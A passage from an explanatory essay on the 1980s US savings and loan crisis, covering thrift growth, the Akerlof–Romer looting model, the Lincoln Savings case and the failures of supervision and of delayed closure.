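Between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, thrift assets rose 56 percent, from $686 billion to $1,068 billion, while commercial and savings banks grew by about 24 percent. In Texas, thrift assets rose by 117 percent, according to the FDIC. House committee figures used by Akerlof and Romer show a 99 percent rise from 1982 to 1986, compared with 27 percent for Texas commercial banks. The two sources disagree on the Texas total, but both show thrifts growing several times as fast as banks. Forty Texas thrifts that later became notorious grew by 299 percent.

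Home mortgages fell from 78 percent of thrift assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986. Between 1982 and 1985, commercial mortgages and land loans rose from 7.4 to 12.1 percent of assets, an increase of $78.6 billion. At thrifts growing more than 50 percent a year, these loans were already 16.6 percent of assets by June 1984. These thrifts got only 59 percent of their money from ordinary retail deposits, while thrifts growing less than 15 percent a year got more than 80 percent. Thrifts also invested in casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC thinks property development loans were most likely the main cause of failures after 1982.

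The fastest-growing thrifts paid above-market rates for large deposits, which is better evidence of gambling than their growth or their new kinds of lending. Congress had widened thrifts' powers so that they would depend less on fixed-rate mortgages, and a sound thrift's mortgage share would also have fallen if it followed that policy.

Their bidding pushed up deposit rates at other lenders. By the end of 1987, Texas thrifts held 44 percent of the assets of all U.S. thrifts that were insolvent even under the regulators' lenient accounting. Sound banks and thrifts in the state had to pay a "Texas premium" of about half a percentage point or more above deposit rates elsewhere. In early 1989, two Houston-area thrifts awaiting federal takeover raised their rates repeatedly within a few days to match each other, and executives at other thrifts complained that they had to follow.

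Lawrence White argues instead that weak Texas thrifts paid the premium because depositors wanted compensation for risk, not because the thrifts were chasing new money. There is evidence for both explanations. The premium at Texas banks and thrifts peaked in mid-1987 and fell as regulators merged some of the highest payers and replaced expensive deposits at others. By the end of 1989 Texas banks were paying only 0.08 percentage points more than banks elsewhere. But at insolvent thrifts the premium rose through 1989, while people doubted that the FSLIC could afford to close them, and fell quickly once Congress had provided the money. Some depositors were evidently worried despite their insurance. White accepts that healthy Texas thrifts also had to pay a smaller premium, so the weak thrifts raised costs for the sound ones whatever their motives.

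### Empire Savings and the loan that paid its own interest

Empire Savings and Loan of Mesquite, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983. Large CDs made up over 90 percent of its liabilities, and it paid about one percentage point more interest on them than banks did.

In Akerlof and Romer's account, a group of developers and thrift owners sold land back and forth to one another at rising prices. Because the parcels were alike, a friendly appraiser could use each sale as evidence of what the others were worth, and Empire made loans based on those values. Regulations limited how much a thrift could lend to one borrower, so Empire needed more and more borrowers. It paid finder's fees to people who brought in new "developers", who needed only a financial statement clean enough to satisfy an examiner. Empire failed in March 1984. The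 Bank Board then limited how fast thrifts could grow, and the industry's growth fell from nearly 20 percent in 1984 to less than 10 percent in 1985.

Construction loans like Empire's could look profitable for years because thrifts lent developers the money to cover interest and fees. In an example from the FDIC, a developer asks to borrow $1 million for two years. The thrift charges 12 percent a year, or $240,000, and a fee of 4 percent, or $40,000. It adds both sums to the loan, which becomes $1.28 million, and pays itself out of the proceeds.

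In the first year the thrift reports income of $160,000 from the fee and a year's interest, though the developer has paid nothing. If the thrift pays 10 percent on its deposits, it owes depositors $100,000 and reports a profit of $60,000 before running costs. The required capital was 3 percent of deposits, or about $30,000 for this loan, so the owners could pay themselves a dividend of twice what they had put in. Because no cash has come in, the thrift must find new deposits to pay both the interest and the dividend.

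The developer cannot miss a payment while the interest reserve lasts, so a hopeless project looks as good as a sound one. Suppose the houses sell for $900,000 at the end of the second year. With interest, the thrift owes depositors about $1.21 million, plus whatever it borrowed to pay its owners. Often the developer had not personally guaranteed the loan and could walk away. Fees from new loans could hide the losses on old ones. At the fastest-growing thrifts, loan fees accounted for almost all net income in 1983 and 1984.

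A loan like this could be a gamble that property prices would rise far enough for the developer to repay the $1.28 million in full. But owners who took their money out in the first year did not need the loan to be repaid.

### The Akerlof and Romer model

Akerlof and Romer's model of looting has no uncertainty at all, so gambling is impossible in it. It covers three dates.

1. At date 0 the owners put in some capital, take in deposits L and buy a set of assets, A. The capital must be at least a fixed share of the assets.
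2. At date 1 the assets pay p₁(A), and the owners may pay themselves a dividend of up to M(A). Accounting rules and regulations set this limit, which can depend on which assets they bought. The thrift can take new deposits to pay the dividend.
3. At date 2 the assets pay p₂(A) and the thrift repays its depositors with interest. The owners keep anything left over, and the government covers any shortfall.

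The most the thrift can be worth at date 1, V*, is the largest value, over all the assets the owners could choose, of

p₁(A) + p₂(A) ÷ (1 + r₂) − (1 + r₁)L

where r₁ and r₂ are the interest rates in the two periods. The dividend does not appear in this formula, because every dollar the thrift borrows to pay it must be repaid with interest. M* is the largest dividend the rules would allow for any choice of assets. If M* is no greater than V*, the owners do best by choosing the most valuable assets and running the thrift honestly. If M* is greater than V*, they choose whichever assets allow the largest dividend, take it, and default at date 2.

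Ignore interest and suppose a thrift has $103 of assets and $100 of deposits. If the owners run it honestly, it is worth $3 to them. They could instead have the thrift spend its $103 on a project that is worth only $83 but produces enough paper profit to let them pay themselves an $8 dividend. They take in $8 more deposits, pay the dividend and later default, owing $108 with $83 of assets. The owners are $5 better off than if they had been honest, and the insurer loses $25. The other $20 was lost on a bad project that the owners had no reason to avoid. Akerlof and Romer chose the word looting because rioters also destroy far more than they carry away.

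The thrift in this example was solvent when its owners decided to ruin it. Owners who gamble hope the thrift will survive, whereas owners who loot it do best if it fails after paying them.

Some looting was legal. A thrift that took over an insolvent one could write off the resulting goodwill over as many as forty years, while booking the discount on the acquired mortgages as income over about seven. In Akerlof and Romer's example, a thrift that takes over $3.8 billion of deposits and mortgages worth $3 billion can pay out an extra $43 million a year for seven years, even though the deal makes it poorer. Akerlof and Romer think that illegal methods offered much more, so they extend the model to include fraud. The owners then compare V* with the most they can take minus the expected cost of prosecution and lawsuits. William Black, a former official of the commission that investigated the crisis,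 explained why owners who could loot legally broke the law. They could take only a limited amount through salaries and dividends before regulators noticed, and to keep taking money they had to make more illegal loans so that old ones wouldn't default.

### What happened to building in Dallas

If thrifts were lending without caring whether buildings would find tenants, construction should have continued after office vacancies rose. Akerlof and Romer compare Dallas–Fort Worth, the center of the Texas thrift business, with Houston.

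| | Dallas: new offices (million sq. ft.) | Dallas: vacant | Houston: new offices (million sq. ft.) | Houston: vacant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 14.8 | 11% | 22.5 | 8% |
| 1983 | 14.9 | 20% | 29.2 | 20% |
| 1984 | 10.8 | 19% | 10.9 | 24% |
| 1985 (estimates) | 20.0 | 23% | 3.5 | 24% |
| 1986 | 14.1 | 32% | 4.3 | 32% |
| 1987 | 7.3 | 32% | 0.6 | 29% |

In 1983, a fifth of the offices in both Houston and Dallas were vacant. Builders in Houston, where the economy depended on oil, mostly stopped within two years, but builders in Dallas put up an estimated 20 million square feet in 1985. That June, Dallas developer Wayne Swearingen complained that lenders were financing new buildings for developers whose existing ones were empty.

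Akerlof and Romer think looters also misled honest builders. In their model, some developers study demand directly, while others infer it from the price of land. When looters finance extra purchases, land prices rise and the developers who rely on prices buy more. If nine in ten developers rely on prices, the effect is ten times what it would be if none did. Robert Hall, who discussed the paper when it was presented, found such naivety hard to believe, since the trade press was already warning of overbuilding. A Dallas developer had asked in print in June 1982 how the market would absorb so much space. The building figures are good evidence that lenders had stopped caring about vacancies, but weaker evidence of looting, because a thrift gambling on a recovery in rents would also have financed new buildings despite the glut.

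### Telling a looter from a gambler

One way to tell gambling from looting is to look at how carefully the thrift lent. Each bad loan reduces a gambler's winnings, so even a reckless gambler has reason to check borrowers and keep records. Many failed thrifts kept no reasonable loan records, did not verify what borrowers told them, and in some cases did not require an application. Akerlof and Romer regard this as strong evidence that the owners expected to leave the losses to someone else.

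Another test is whether the loan could have paid off in any plausible future. FCA, a California thrift that reached $34 billion of assets, reportedly lent to any developer willing to pay 20 percent interest plus fees, terms that mainly attract people who do not expect to repay. But a high interest rate alone does not distinguish looting from gambling, because a gambler seeking high returns would also charge more. Texas thrifts that later failed charged an average of 0.76 percentage points more on mortgages than those that survived, and the fastest-growing failures charged 1.48 points more.

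The most direct sign of looting is that the owners receive money before anyone knows how the investment will turn out. In 1988 Southmark Corporation traded a group of companies to its subsidiary, San Jacinto Savings of Houston, for real estate. An investment bank valued the companies at $140.6 million, and regulators approved the trade on that basis. By 1990 the companies were clearly worth less than nothing.

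Hall's main criticism was that the paper has too little evidence of this kind. It describes at length how thrifts inflated their income but seldom traces what owners took. Its account of Empire, for example, does not show that the owners gained anything. Hall thought managers might instead have been caught up in a frenzy of bad lending. According to the FDIC's history, most thrifts were not riddled with fraud, but few had managers who understood construction lending, which gives some support to simple incompetence as an explanation.

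Gregory Mankiw, the other discussant, argued that looting and gambling go together, because an owner taking huge risks would be prudent to draw out as much money as possible in case the bets fail. Mankiw also doubted that anyone can tell a hopeless loan from a very risky one after a crash. He suggested that the owners of Texas thrifts might have become financial heroes if the price of oil had doubled in 1986 instead of halving.

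Empire failed two years before oil prices collapsed, so the collapse does not explain its losses well, though it is a fair explanation for losses on Texas property in general. Higher oil prices also could not have made the San Jacinto trade fair. The case for looting is therefore strong at particular thrifts and much less certain for the industry. Akerlof and Romer list thrifts where investigators most strongly suspected fraud. Those failures cost about $54 billion, but that sum also includes losses from gambling, bad management and the interest rates of the 1970s.

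### Evidence from share prices

If deposit insurance rewards weak thrifts for taking risks, investors should pay more for a weak thrift's shares when it moves into riskier assets. In a 1992 study that Brewer and Mondschean summarize, Elijah Brewer tested this on 63 thrifts and their holding companies from 1981 to 1987. He ranked them by how far returns on their shares would have to fall below average to wipe out the shareholders, then put the 40 percent closest to failure in a high-risk group and the safest 40 percent in a low-risk group.

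Brewer then estimated how share returns changed when a thrift shifted its assets, controlling for stock and bond market movements and changes in the thrift's debt. In the high-risk group, a shift from home mortgages to commercial mortgages, development loans, subsidiaries, or consumer and business loans brought a one-time rise in share returns. In the low-risk group, the same shifts had no detectable effect. The high-risk thrifts already had much less capital at market prices than the low-risk thrifts in 1984, so their weakness seems to have come before the risky investments. The two groups' assets were not dramatically different. At the end of 1987, development loans were 3.7 percent of assets at the high-risk thrifts and 2.7 percent at the low-risk thrifts.

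If investors had bid up the shares because they thought the new business was profitable, the shares of strong thrifts should have risen too. A more serious weakness is that Brewer ranked the thrifts partly by their share returns, which are also the outcome being studied. The sample includes only thrifts with traded shares, so it leaves out those with a single owner, where looting was easiest. The result also shows how investors valued a risk, which is only indirect evidence of why managers took it.

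Brewer and Mondschean studied 75 publicly traded thrifts from 1987 to 1989. Those with more development loans and junk bonds (high-interest bonds from companies with poor credit) had more volatile shares. They also paid higher interest on CDs above $100,000, which were not fully insured, so depositors with money at risk saw the danger before the losses came. When thrifts with tangible capital below 3 percent of assets bought more junk bonds, their share returns rose. Buying more had no significant effect on returns at better-capitalized thrifts.

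Thrifts with more direct real estate investments had less volatile shares, but Gan's study of Texas thrifts used such investments as a sign of risk. The results may differ because Gan's thrifts faced a regional property crash. The results for junk bonds come from a few thrifts, since the fifty largest holders owned more than 95 percent of the industry's junk bonds.

### Evidence from deposit rates

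Another study by Brewer and Mondschean, covering 1987 to 1991, included ordinary retail deposits. According to the FDIC, it found that thrifts with less capital and riskier assets paid higher rates, relative to Treasury bills, on both large and retail deposits. Depositors' fear of loss can explain the higher rates on large deposits. Fully insured savers should not have needed compensation for risk, so Brewer and Mondschean attribute the extra interest on retail deposits to insolvent thrifts bidding for money to gamble with.

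This is the closest any of these studies comes to observing the bidding itself, but it relies on savers fully trusting their insurance. Douglas Cook and Lewis Spellman argued in 1990 that some savers doubted the government would pay, or worried about delays and having to reinvest at lower rates. The rise in the premium at insolvent thrifts in 1989 suggests that such doubts were real. The retail premium probably reflects both the thrifts' bidding and savers' doubts, and the study as reported does not separate them.

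Shoven and colleagues went much further, claiming that the bidding raised interest rates across the whole economy. After inflation, short-term Treasury bills returned an average of 0.1 percent a year from 1926 to 1981 and 4.7 percent for the rest of the 1980s. Shoven and colleagues argued that insured CDs were so similar to Treasury bills that the government had to pay more to borrow when insolvent thrifts raised their CD rates.

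As evidence, they counted how often each state's institutions appeared on *Money* magazine's monthly lists of the highest rates on six-month CDs. In the second half of 1986, Texas had 22 of the 30 places and Arizona had four. Deposits at Texas thrifts grew 60 percent faster than the national average that year, and deposits in Arizona grew almost twice as fast as the average. If the bidding raised Treasury rates by half a percentage point for ten years, the extra interest would have cost the government about $73 billion in 1990 dollars.

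The state figures support the narrower point that insured money went where rates were highest. But Shoven and colleagues had no data on individual thrifts and no direct evidence that the money would otherwise have gone into Treasury bills. The half point is an assumption, and they say they could not determine how much of the rise in interest rates was due to thrifts. They reject government deficits as a full explanation partly because real rates rose in 1980 and 1981, before the deficits did. The same objection applies to thrifts, since only 43 were insolvent by the tangible measure at the end of 1980 and their rapid growth did not start until after 1982. At most, bidding by thrifts helped to keep rates high later in the decade.

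### Shareholders and depositor-owners

Comparing shareholder-owned thrifts with mutuals avoids some of these problems, since both had the same insurer and premium rate. Depositors own a mutual, so they could lose as depositors whatever they might gain as owners by putting deposits at risk. Shareholders, by contrast, can gain at the expense of depositors or the insurer.

Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that profits varied more at shareholder-owned thrifts than at mutuals between 1982 and 1988. When mutuals converted to shareholder ownership, their risky investments increased and their profits became more variable. Akerlof and Romer cite an earlier count by Esty, in which 26.8 percent of shareholder-owned thrifts failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1 percent of mutuals. In *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting*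 (1997), Esty followed two thrifts that had been similar before 1983. One converted, then adopted a riskier strategy, and made large payments to its controlling shareholders before it failed. This is the pattern Akerlof and Romer describe, although a single pair of thrifts can't show how common it was.

Thrifts chose whether to convert to stock ownership, so conversion may not have caused the added risk. An ambitious manager might convert a mutual in order to expand, and that ambition would explain both the new shareholders and the risk. Other researchers doubt that the added risk was a sign of abuse, or that risk rose much. Simons (1992), writing for the Boston Fed, sets out the argument that managers of mutuals prefer safe but less profitable projects, so conversion may lead to riskier but better investments. Jahera (2006) compared thrifts' finances before and after conversion and found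 no significant changes.

*Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) found the same gap in a later crisis. Small mutuals failed at a much lower rate than small shareholder-owned thrifts between 2007 and 2013, even after allowing for local economic conditions and differences between the thrifts. Construction and land development was the only type of lending that predicted failure. By then premiums varied with risk for most thrifts, so ownership evidently matters even without a flat premium. This strengthens Esty's main finding, but it makes the gap of the 1980s harder to attribute to the FSLIC's pricing of insurance.

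### What changed when the assistance ended

A sudden policy change in 1989 provides a different kind of test. Until then the FSLIC often kept failed thrifts operating by giving them money or helping a buyer, and shareholders could keep part of their stake. It handled nearly 70 percent of failures this way. In February 1989 President George H. W. Bush announced a new agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, which at first could only sell failed thrifts or close them. Rescues fell from 158 in 1988 to three in 1989 and then to none. In *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* (Kansas City Fed, 2022), Sharma examines whether surviving thrifts became more careful.

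Sharma reasoned that shareholders now had more to lose from failure, while the insured depositors who owned mutuals would be repaid under either policy. Sharma therefore used mutuals as the comparison group. For each type of asset, Sharma measured the change in its share of shareholder-owned thrifts' balance sheets after the announcement and subtracted the change at mutuals. Shareholder-owned thrifts moved away from risky loans on apartment buildings and toward relatively safe securities. Sharma estimates that without the announcement they would have made $3.6 billion of apartment and business loans instead of $1.1 billion, and would have held almost none of their $4.5 billion of securities.

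Contrary to expectation, shareholder-owned thrifts slightly increased their construction and land loans and their direct investments in real estate compared with mutuals. These assets had done much damage earlier in the decade. Sharma finds that the move toward safer assets outweighed this increase. The amounts are small for an industry with about $1,250 billion of assets.

Congress also passed a law in August 1989 that raised capital requirements and replaced the thrifts' regulator. Sharma argues that comparing the two kinds of thrift removes the effect of changes that applied to both. That works only if the new rules affected both equally, and stricter capital rules would constrain one kind more if its thrifts had less capital. The study also covers only thrifts still operating in 1989, after many of the most reckless had failed. It offers evidence that owners who expect a rescue take somewhat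 more risk, which is a milder problem than an insolvent owner gambling with nothing left to lose.

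## Weak supervision

The flat premium did nothing to discourage gambling or looting, so that job fell to regulation and supervision. Regulation means setting rules on what a thrift may do, and supervision means finding out what each thrift is doing and making it stop if necessary. For example, a rule may limit how much a thrift can lend to one borrower. An examiner then has to read the loan files to discover that five borrowers are fronts for the same developer, and somebody has to order the thrift to stop lending to them. In the early 1980s Congress and several states relaxed the rules, while the Bank Board became less able to supervise.

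### Wider lending powers

The 1980 law let federally chartered thrifts lend developers money to buy land and build on it. The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 removed the limit on the size of a loan relative to the property's value, so a thrift could lend a developer the full appraised value of a project. A thrift that lends three quarters of a building's value is protected until the price falls by more than a quarter, but one that lends the full value can lose money if the price falls at all or if the appraisal was too high.

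Federal law still limited how much a thrift could invest in the newer kinds of business, but some states allowed much more. A thrift could choose between a federal and a state charter, and state regulators lost fees and influence when thrifts switched to federal charters. Between 1980 and 1982 the assets of California's state-chartered thrifts fell from $82 billion to less than $30 billion, as many of the largest switched. The legislature responded with the Nolan Act, which from January 1983 let state-chartered thrifts invest in real estate and subsidiaries without limit. Florida had almost no state-chartered thrifts before it passed a series of permissive laws between 1980 and 1984. The states collected the fees, but the FSLIC insured the deposits, so a state paid little of the cost if its thrifts failed.

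California's thrift regulator had 178 staff in 1978 and 44 in 1983. White thinks thrifts' wider powers were sensible and overdue, but that it was a mistake to cut examiners and relax capital and accounting rules at the same time, when so many thrifts had little left to lose.

### Examiners and supervisors

The Reagan administration wanted a smaller government and encouraged all the bank and thrift agencies to employ fewer examiners, even though the institutions they examined, not taxpayers, paid for them. The pressure fell hardest on the Bank Board, because the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) controlled its staffing and pay. In 1984 the average examiner earned $24,775 at the Bank Board, $30,764 at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (which supervises national banks), $32,505 at the FDIC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve. Thrifts regularly hired the Bank Board's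 experienced examiners at much higher pay, which left few people to train the new ones.

These examiners checked whether a thrift was following the rules more than whether its loans were safe. That had been enough while thrifts held mostly home mortgages, but it was little help in judging a loan for a half-built office block. According to the FDIC, until 1987 thrift examiners had no authority to classify assets by how likely borrowers were to repay, or to make a thrift promptly set aside money for expected losses. An examiner could report a hopeless loan, but the thrift could go on counting it at full value.

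The examiners, who were federal employees reporting to Washington, also had no say in what was done about a troubled thrift. Supervisory agents made those decisions. They worked for the twelve regional Home Loan Banks, and the thrifts in each region owned those banks. The president of each Home Loan Bank was the region's chief supervisor and in practice answered to nobody. Examiners suspected the better-paid agents of being friends of the industry, and the agents thought the examiners were obsessed with trivial details.

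An examination report went through several layers of review and sometimes took months to reach the agent. The delay hardly mattered for a traditional thrift, but Empire Savings grew by roughly 14 percent a month between 1981 and 1983, so a six-month-old report would have described it at less than half its current size.

### Enforcement

The Bank Board had much the same legal powers as the bank regulators. It could issue a cease-and-desist order, which requires a thrift to stop a dangerous or illegal practice, and it could ban a person from working in the industry. If a thrift contested an order, the case could take a long time, and through 1984 the Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers for more than 3,000 thrifts. It therefore preferred voluntary agreements, softened the terms of its orders and pursued only the strongest cases. It generally avoided accusing thrifts of unsafe practices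 because there were few precedents, and as a result few new ones were set. Norman Strunk, a lobbyist for the thrifts' trade association, later wrote that the association had helped write the law on supervision and had probably given thrifts "too much protection against unwarranted supervisory action".

Supervision was weakest where thrifts were growing fastest. In September 1983 the regional office for Texas and four neighboring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and too few of its staff went with it. The number of examinations in the region fell by a third and stayed low through 1984 and 1985. White thinks the office moved for sensible reasons and that the timing was an accident.

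The Bank Board was still slow to act years later, when it had more staff. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 424 thrifts under closer oversight. GAO's *Bank Board Use of Enforcement Actions* (1989) found that the Board had taken no formal action against more than half of them. One district had carried 29 nearly failed thrifts for an average of 2.2 years. Of these, 23 became insolvent, 18 of them without ever facing a formal order. In another case, the Board waited 22 months to issue a cease-and-desist order against a thrift with a history of violations.

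Regulators' ignorance explains little of this delay. In a second report, GAO (1989) reviewed 26 failed thrifts that accounted for more than half of the FSLIC's estimated losses on recent failures. Serious weaknesses in internal controls had contributed to virtually all of the failures. GAO worked from regulatory and examination documents, so much of the evidence had been in the regulators' files.

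### The attempt to tighten the rules

Edwin Gray, who became chairman of the Bank Board in 1983, sided with the industry's more conservative managers, who feared that the new freedoms would endanger the insurance fund. After Empire failed, the Board limited how fast thrifts could grow. Thrifts short of capital could grow only by the interest they credited to existing deposits, and others needed approval to grow by more than 25 percent a year. In January 1985 the Board limited direct investments, in which a thrift buys land, shares or companies itself instead of lending to a buyer. Without special permission, these could not exceed 10 percent of a thrift's assets or twice its regulatory capital, whichever was greater.

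Later in 1985 the Board moved its examiners to the regional Home Loan Banks, where OMB could not limit their pay or numbers. This finally combined examination with supervision, but it put the examiners to work for banks that the thrifts owned. By late 1986 the number of examiners and supervisors had doubled. White, who joined the Board that year, thinks the system was by then far better than in 1983, but the thrifts had already made the worst loans.

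The industry, the administration and important members of Congress fought these changes. Thrift owners and property developers had persuaded some members that the regulators were "Gestapo-like". Not all of this influence depended on campaign money. Most congressional districts had a thrift run by respectable local people, who were not to blame for the high interest rates that had ruined many thrifts. Thomas Romer and Barry Weingast argued in 1991 that Congress was simply helping its constituents, as it usually does. Gupta and Misra (1999) conclude in *Failure and Failure Resolution in the US Thrift and Banking Industries* that a similar crisis could well produce the same response.

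### Lincoln Savings

The best-documented fight was over Lincoln Savings and Loan of California. In February 1984 American Continental Corporation (ACC), a Phoenix home builder run by Charles Keating, bought Lincoln for $51 million. Lincoln had about $1 billion of assets, mostly home loans in southern California, and $34 million of capital. Keating later testified that Lincoln's state charter was one of its attractions, because of the Nolan Act. ACC had told federal regulators it expected to keep Lincoln's managers and local lending unchanged, but it soon replaced the managers and moved most of the business to Phoenix. Three months after the purchase, Gray's Board proposed the limit on direct investments.

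The San Francisco Home Loan Bank and California's regulator examined Lincoln in 1986. They found $1.2 billion of direct investments, about twice the legal limit, along with improper appraisals and missing records. The San Francisco bank did not issue its report until 20 April 1987. On 1 May it recommended that the government take Lincoln over, and the Bank Board in Washington refused.

ACC sued to get Lincoln back after the government finally seized it in April 1989. Judge Sporkin heard 29 days of evidence and ruled for the government in *Lincoln Sav. and Loan Ass'n v. Wall* (Sporkin, 1990). The ruling describes how ACC took money out of Lincoln while the regulators argued. The Board would not let Lincoln pay dividends to its parent, so Lincoln sent ACC 40 percent of its reported profits to cover income tax. Lincoln owed essentially no tax, and ACC had enough past losses to owe none either.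 ACC kept the money, about $94 million for 1984 to 1987.

This gave ACC a reason to invent profits. On 31 March 1987 a Lincoln subsidiary sold 1,000 acres of raw land outside Phoenix for $14 million. The land had cost $3 million, and Lincoln's own appraiser valued it at $9 million. The buyer, a company with a net worth of $31,000, paid $3.5 million down and promised the other $10.5 million in a note that Lincoln could not enforce against the company itself. The buyer never made a payment on the note, and Sporkin found that even the down payment had come indirectly from Lincoln. Lincoln recorded a profit of $11 million and owed ACC $4.4 million in "tax" on it, so Lincoln lost $4.4 million on the sale. Ten such land sales supplied 68 percent of the pre-tax income that Lincoln reported from 1986 to 1988.

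ACC also resisted the examiners directly. At one point Lincoln insisted that they send every request for records through its lawyers in New York. ACC threatened to sue, and in May 1988 the Board signed an agreement that Sporkin called "inexplicable and clearly inappropriate". The Board agreed to overlook Lincoln's past violations, ignore San Francisco's examination and start a new one from Washington. Until the new examination was finished, it would not communicate with San Francisco about Lincoln.

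In return, ACC had to put $10 million of new capital into Lincoln. Lincoln sold a share in one of its investments to another thrift for $30 million, booked a profit of $24.6 million and sent ACC about $10 million of it as tax. ACC could then pay the $10 million back to Lincoln as new capital. Three months later Lincoln bought the share back for $36 million.

The new examination, reported in July 1988, found $800.5 million of doubtful or substandard assets and losses, compared with $47.1 million in the earlier one. The government still took nine more months to act. Lincoln eventually cost taxpayers $2.6 billion.

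### The five senators

According to a chronology in the Los Angeles Times (1991), senators Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle, who had all received large contributions from Keating, met the San Francisco examiners on 9 April 1987. On the same day Lincoln sent ACC $4.5 million, most of it from the land sale nine days earlier.

The Senate Ethics Committee concluded that Cranston had treated Keating's contributions as a reason to help him. Cranston had raised nearly $1 million from Keating for his own campaigns, his party and voter registration groups, and had contacted federal officials 13 times for Lincoln, according to a Los Angeles Times (1991) report on the findings. The committee reprimanded Cranston in November 1991, although he had broken no law or specific Senate rule. It criticized the other four senators in written statements for poor judgment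 and appearing to act improperly, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

The committee also advised senators to disregard a person's contributions when deciding whether to contact an agency on that person's behalf. Under this advice, reprinted in the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Senate Ethics Manual* (2003), senators in doubt should consider whether the agency is enforcing the law in the case and how close together the contributions and the help come. Both considerations apply to the April 1987 meeting.

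The senators' effect on the outcome is harder to judge. Twenty-two days after the meeting, the San Francisco examiners recommended seizing Lincoln, so the meeting did not deter them. Sporkin blamed the 1988 agreement on ACC's threats to sue and did not discuss the senators, whose conduct was not at issue in the case. Political pressure may have influenced the Board in Washington, but his ruling contains no evidence either way.

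Lincoln also complicates the idea that the industry controlled supervision because thrifts owned the Home Loan Banks. The thrift-owned bank in San Francisco wanted to close Lincoln, and the federal agency in Washington backed down. But the San Francisco bank had approved the tax agreement and never checked how Lincoln was using it, and Sporkin thought its case for a takeover relied too heavily on Lincoln's poor record keeping. A thorough look at one land sale would have given Washington a much stronger reason to act.

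### Could better supervisors have stopped it?

In *Lessons from the Savings and Loan Debacle*, England (1992) accepts that oversight was badly lacking but attributes most of the damage to deposit insurance and the shortage of capital, which led even honest managers to gamble for resurrection. England argues that government overseers are seldom as skeptical as investors who could lose their own money. If this is right, Congress should have required new capital before granting thrifts new powers, and more examiners would have been a poor substitute.

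Some evidence supports this view. GAO's *Troubled Thrifts* (1989) examined enforcement at 47 nearly failed thrifts from 1986 to 1988, when the Board had many more staff, and found that the Board's actions did not always prevent or correct violations. Lincoln's circular $10 million shows how an owner can satisfy an order without changing anything. Gupta and Misra also cite a study by Edward Kane and Robert Hendershott, which found that credit unions, cooperatives owned by their depositors, did far better than thrifts in the 1980s. Kane and Hendershott attributed this partly to the difficulty of converting credit unions to shareholder ownership and partly to monitoring by other credit unions and private monitors. The comparison therefore also suggests that good oversight helps.

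The case for supervision is strongest for rules that examiners could enforce without outwitting the owners. An examiner may struggle to prove that a land sale is a sham, but anyone can see from a thrift's accounts how fast it is growing. American Diversified Savings of Lodi, California, grew from $11 million in 1982 to $978 million in 1985. If the 25 percent limit on annual growth had applied throughout, it could have reached only about $21 million without approval. The limit did not remove the owners' reason to gamble, but it reduced how much insured money they could gamble with. Industry growth halved after the Board introduced it, though the stricter rules on capital and direct investments probably contributed. The FDIC also restricted weak savings banks more tightly, and their failures cost far less.

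Lincoln offers a more direct test. In 1989 the House banking committee asked the FDIC for its view of how Lincoln had been supervised. Seidman (1989), in *Lincoln Savings and Loan Association of California*, reported that FDIC examiners had read the 1986 findings and would have sought an immediate cease-and-desist order. The examiners knew by then that Lincoln had failed, and the FDIC had an interest in looking tougher than the agency it was replacing. But Lincoln's investments were at twice the legal limit, and an examiner could have objected to that without hindsight.

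Lincoln's auditors also show how much depends on individuals. In 1988 Janice Vincent of the accounting firm Arthur Young refused to let Lincoln record a profit of about $59 million on an exchange of shares. Keating told her that ACC might have to declare bankruptcy without it, and tried to have her removed from the audit. She did not give in, the Securities and Exchange Commission later agreed with her, and ACC filed for bankruptcy in April 1989. But other accountants at the firm had accepted the profits on the land sales. Jack Atchison, who had led the firm's audit of Lincoln, had left for a highly paid job there.

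Deposit insurance and missing capital explain why so many owners wanted to take these risks, but not why the Board let them for years. Better supervision would have cost very little. Raising examiners' pay to the FDIC's average would have cost less than $8 million a year, even if the Board had employed a thousand of them. Higher pay would have helped the Board find problems sooner, though at Lincoln the examiners had found enough to warrant action by 1986, but their superiors did not act on it. GAO's *Bank and Thrift Examinations*, which reviews the reforms that followed the crisis, says perhaps the most important unanswered question is whether finding problems earlier will make regulators act in time.

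Examiners also could not fix the shortage of money for closing insolvent thrifts in 1987. The FSLIC was itself $6.3 billion in deficit by the end of 1986.

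## Delayed closure

The FSLIC ran out of money while hundreds of insolvent thrifts stayed open. Forbearance is when a regulator lets a firm keep operating even though it is insolvent or breaks the capital rules. In the 1970s the Bank Board acted quickly when a thrift's capital fell below the 5 percent minimum, according to GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1987). At the end of 1982, by ordinary accounting, 222 thrifts were insolvent and another 916 had capital of less than 3 percent, but the Board let most of them keep operating.

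### The case for waiting

In 1982 there were respectable reasons to wait. Most borrowers were paying, and the thrifts' loans had lost value only because interest rates had risen. An 8 percent mortgage that is worth $71,300 when new loans pay 12 percent is worth its full $100,000 again if rates return to 8 percent. Many officials therefore regarded the losses as existing only on paper. Roger Mehle, who had been an assistant Treasury secretary, argued that thrifts had no serious problem because mortgage payments arrived in cash, while most of the interest they owed was merely credited to savers' accounts. (Savers could withdraw that interest whenever they liked, so the debt was real.)

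The FSLIC also could not afford to close the insolvent thrifts. A national commission estimated in 1993 that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, assuming they owed 10 percent more than their tangible assets were worth. The FSLIC had $6.3 billion. President Reagan's Cabinet Council on Economic Affairs firmly opposed spending government cash on the problem. According to the FDIC, the administration also feared that closing many thrifts at once would alarm the public.

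Delaying closure was a bet that interest rates would fall, and it was a worse bet than it looked. DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, point out that home buyers can refinance when rates fall, so a thrift gains less from a fall than it loses from an equal rise. But mortgage rates stayed above 8 percent for the rest of the 1980s, so refinancing mattered mainly for loans made when rates were near their peak.

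Interest rates did fall, as officials had bet they would. The rate on three-month Treasury bills peaked at 16.3 percent in May 1981 and was below 10 percent by August 1982. GAO concluded five years later that the decision to wait had been "not unreasonable" when officials made it.

### How the Bank Board made thrifts look solvent

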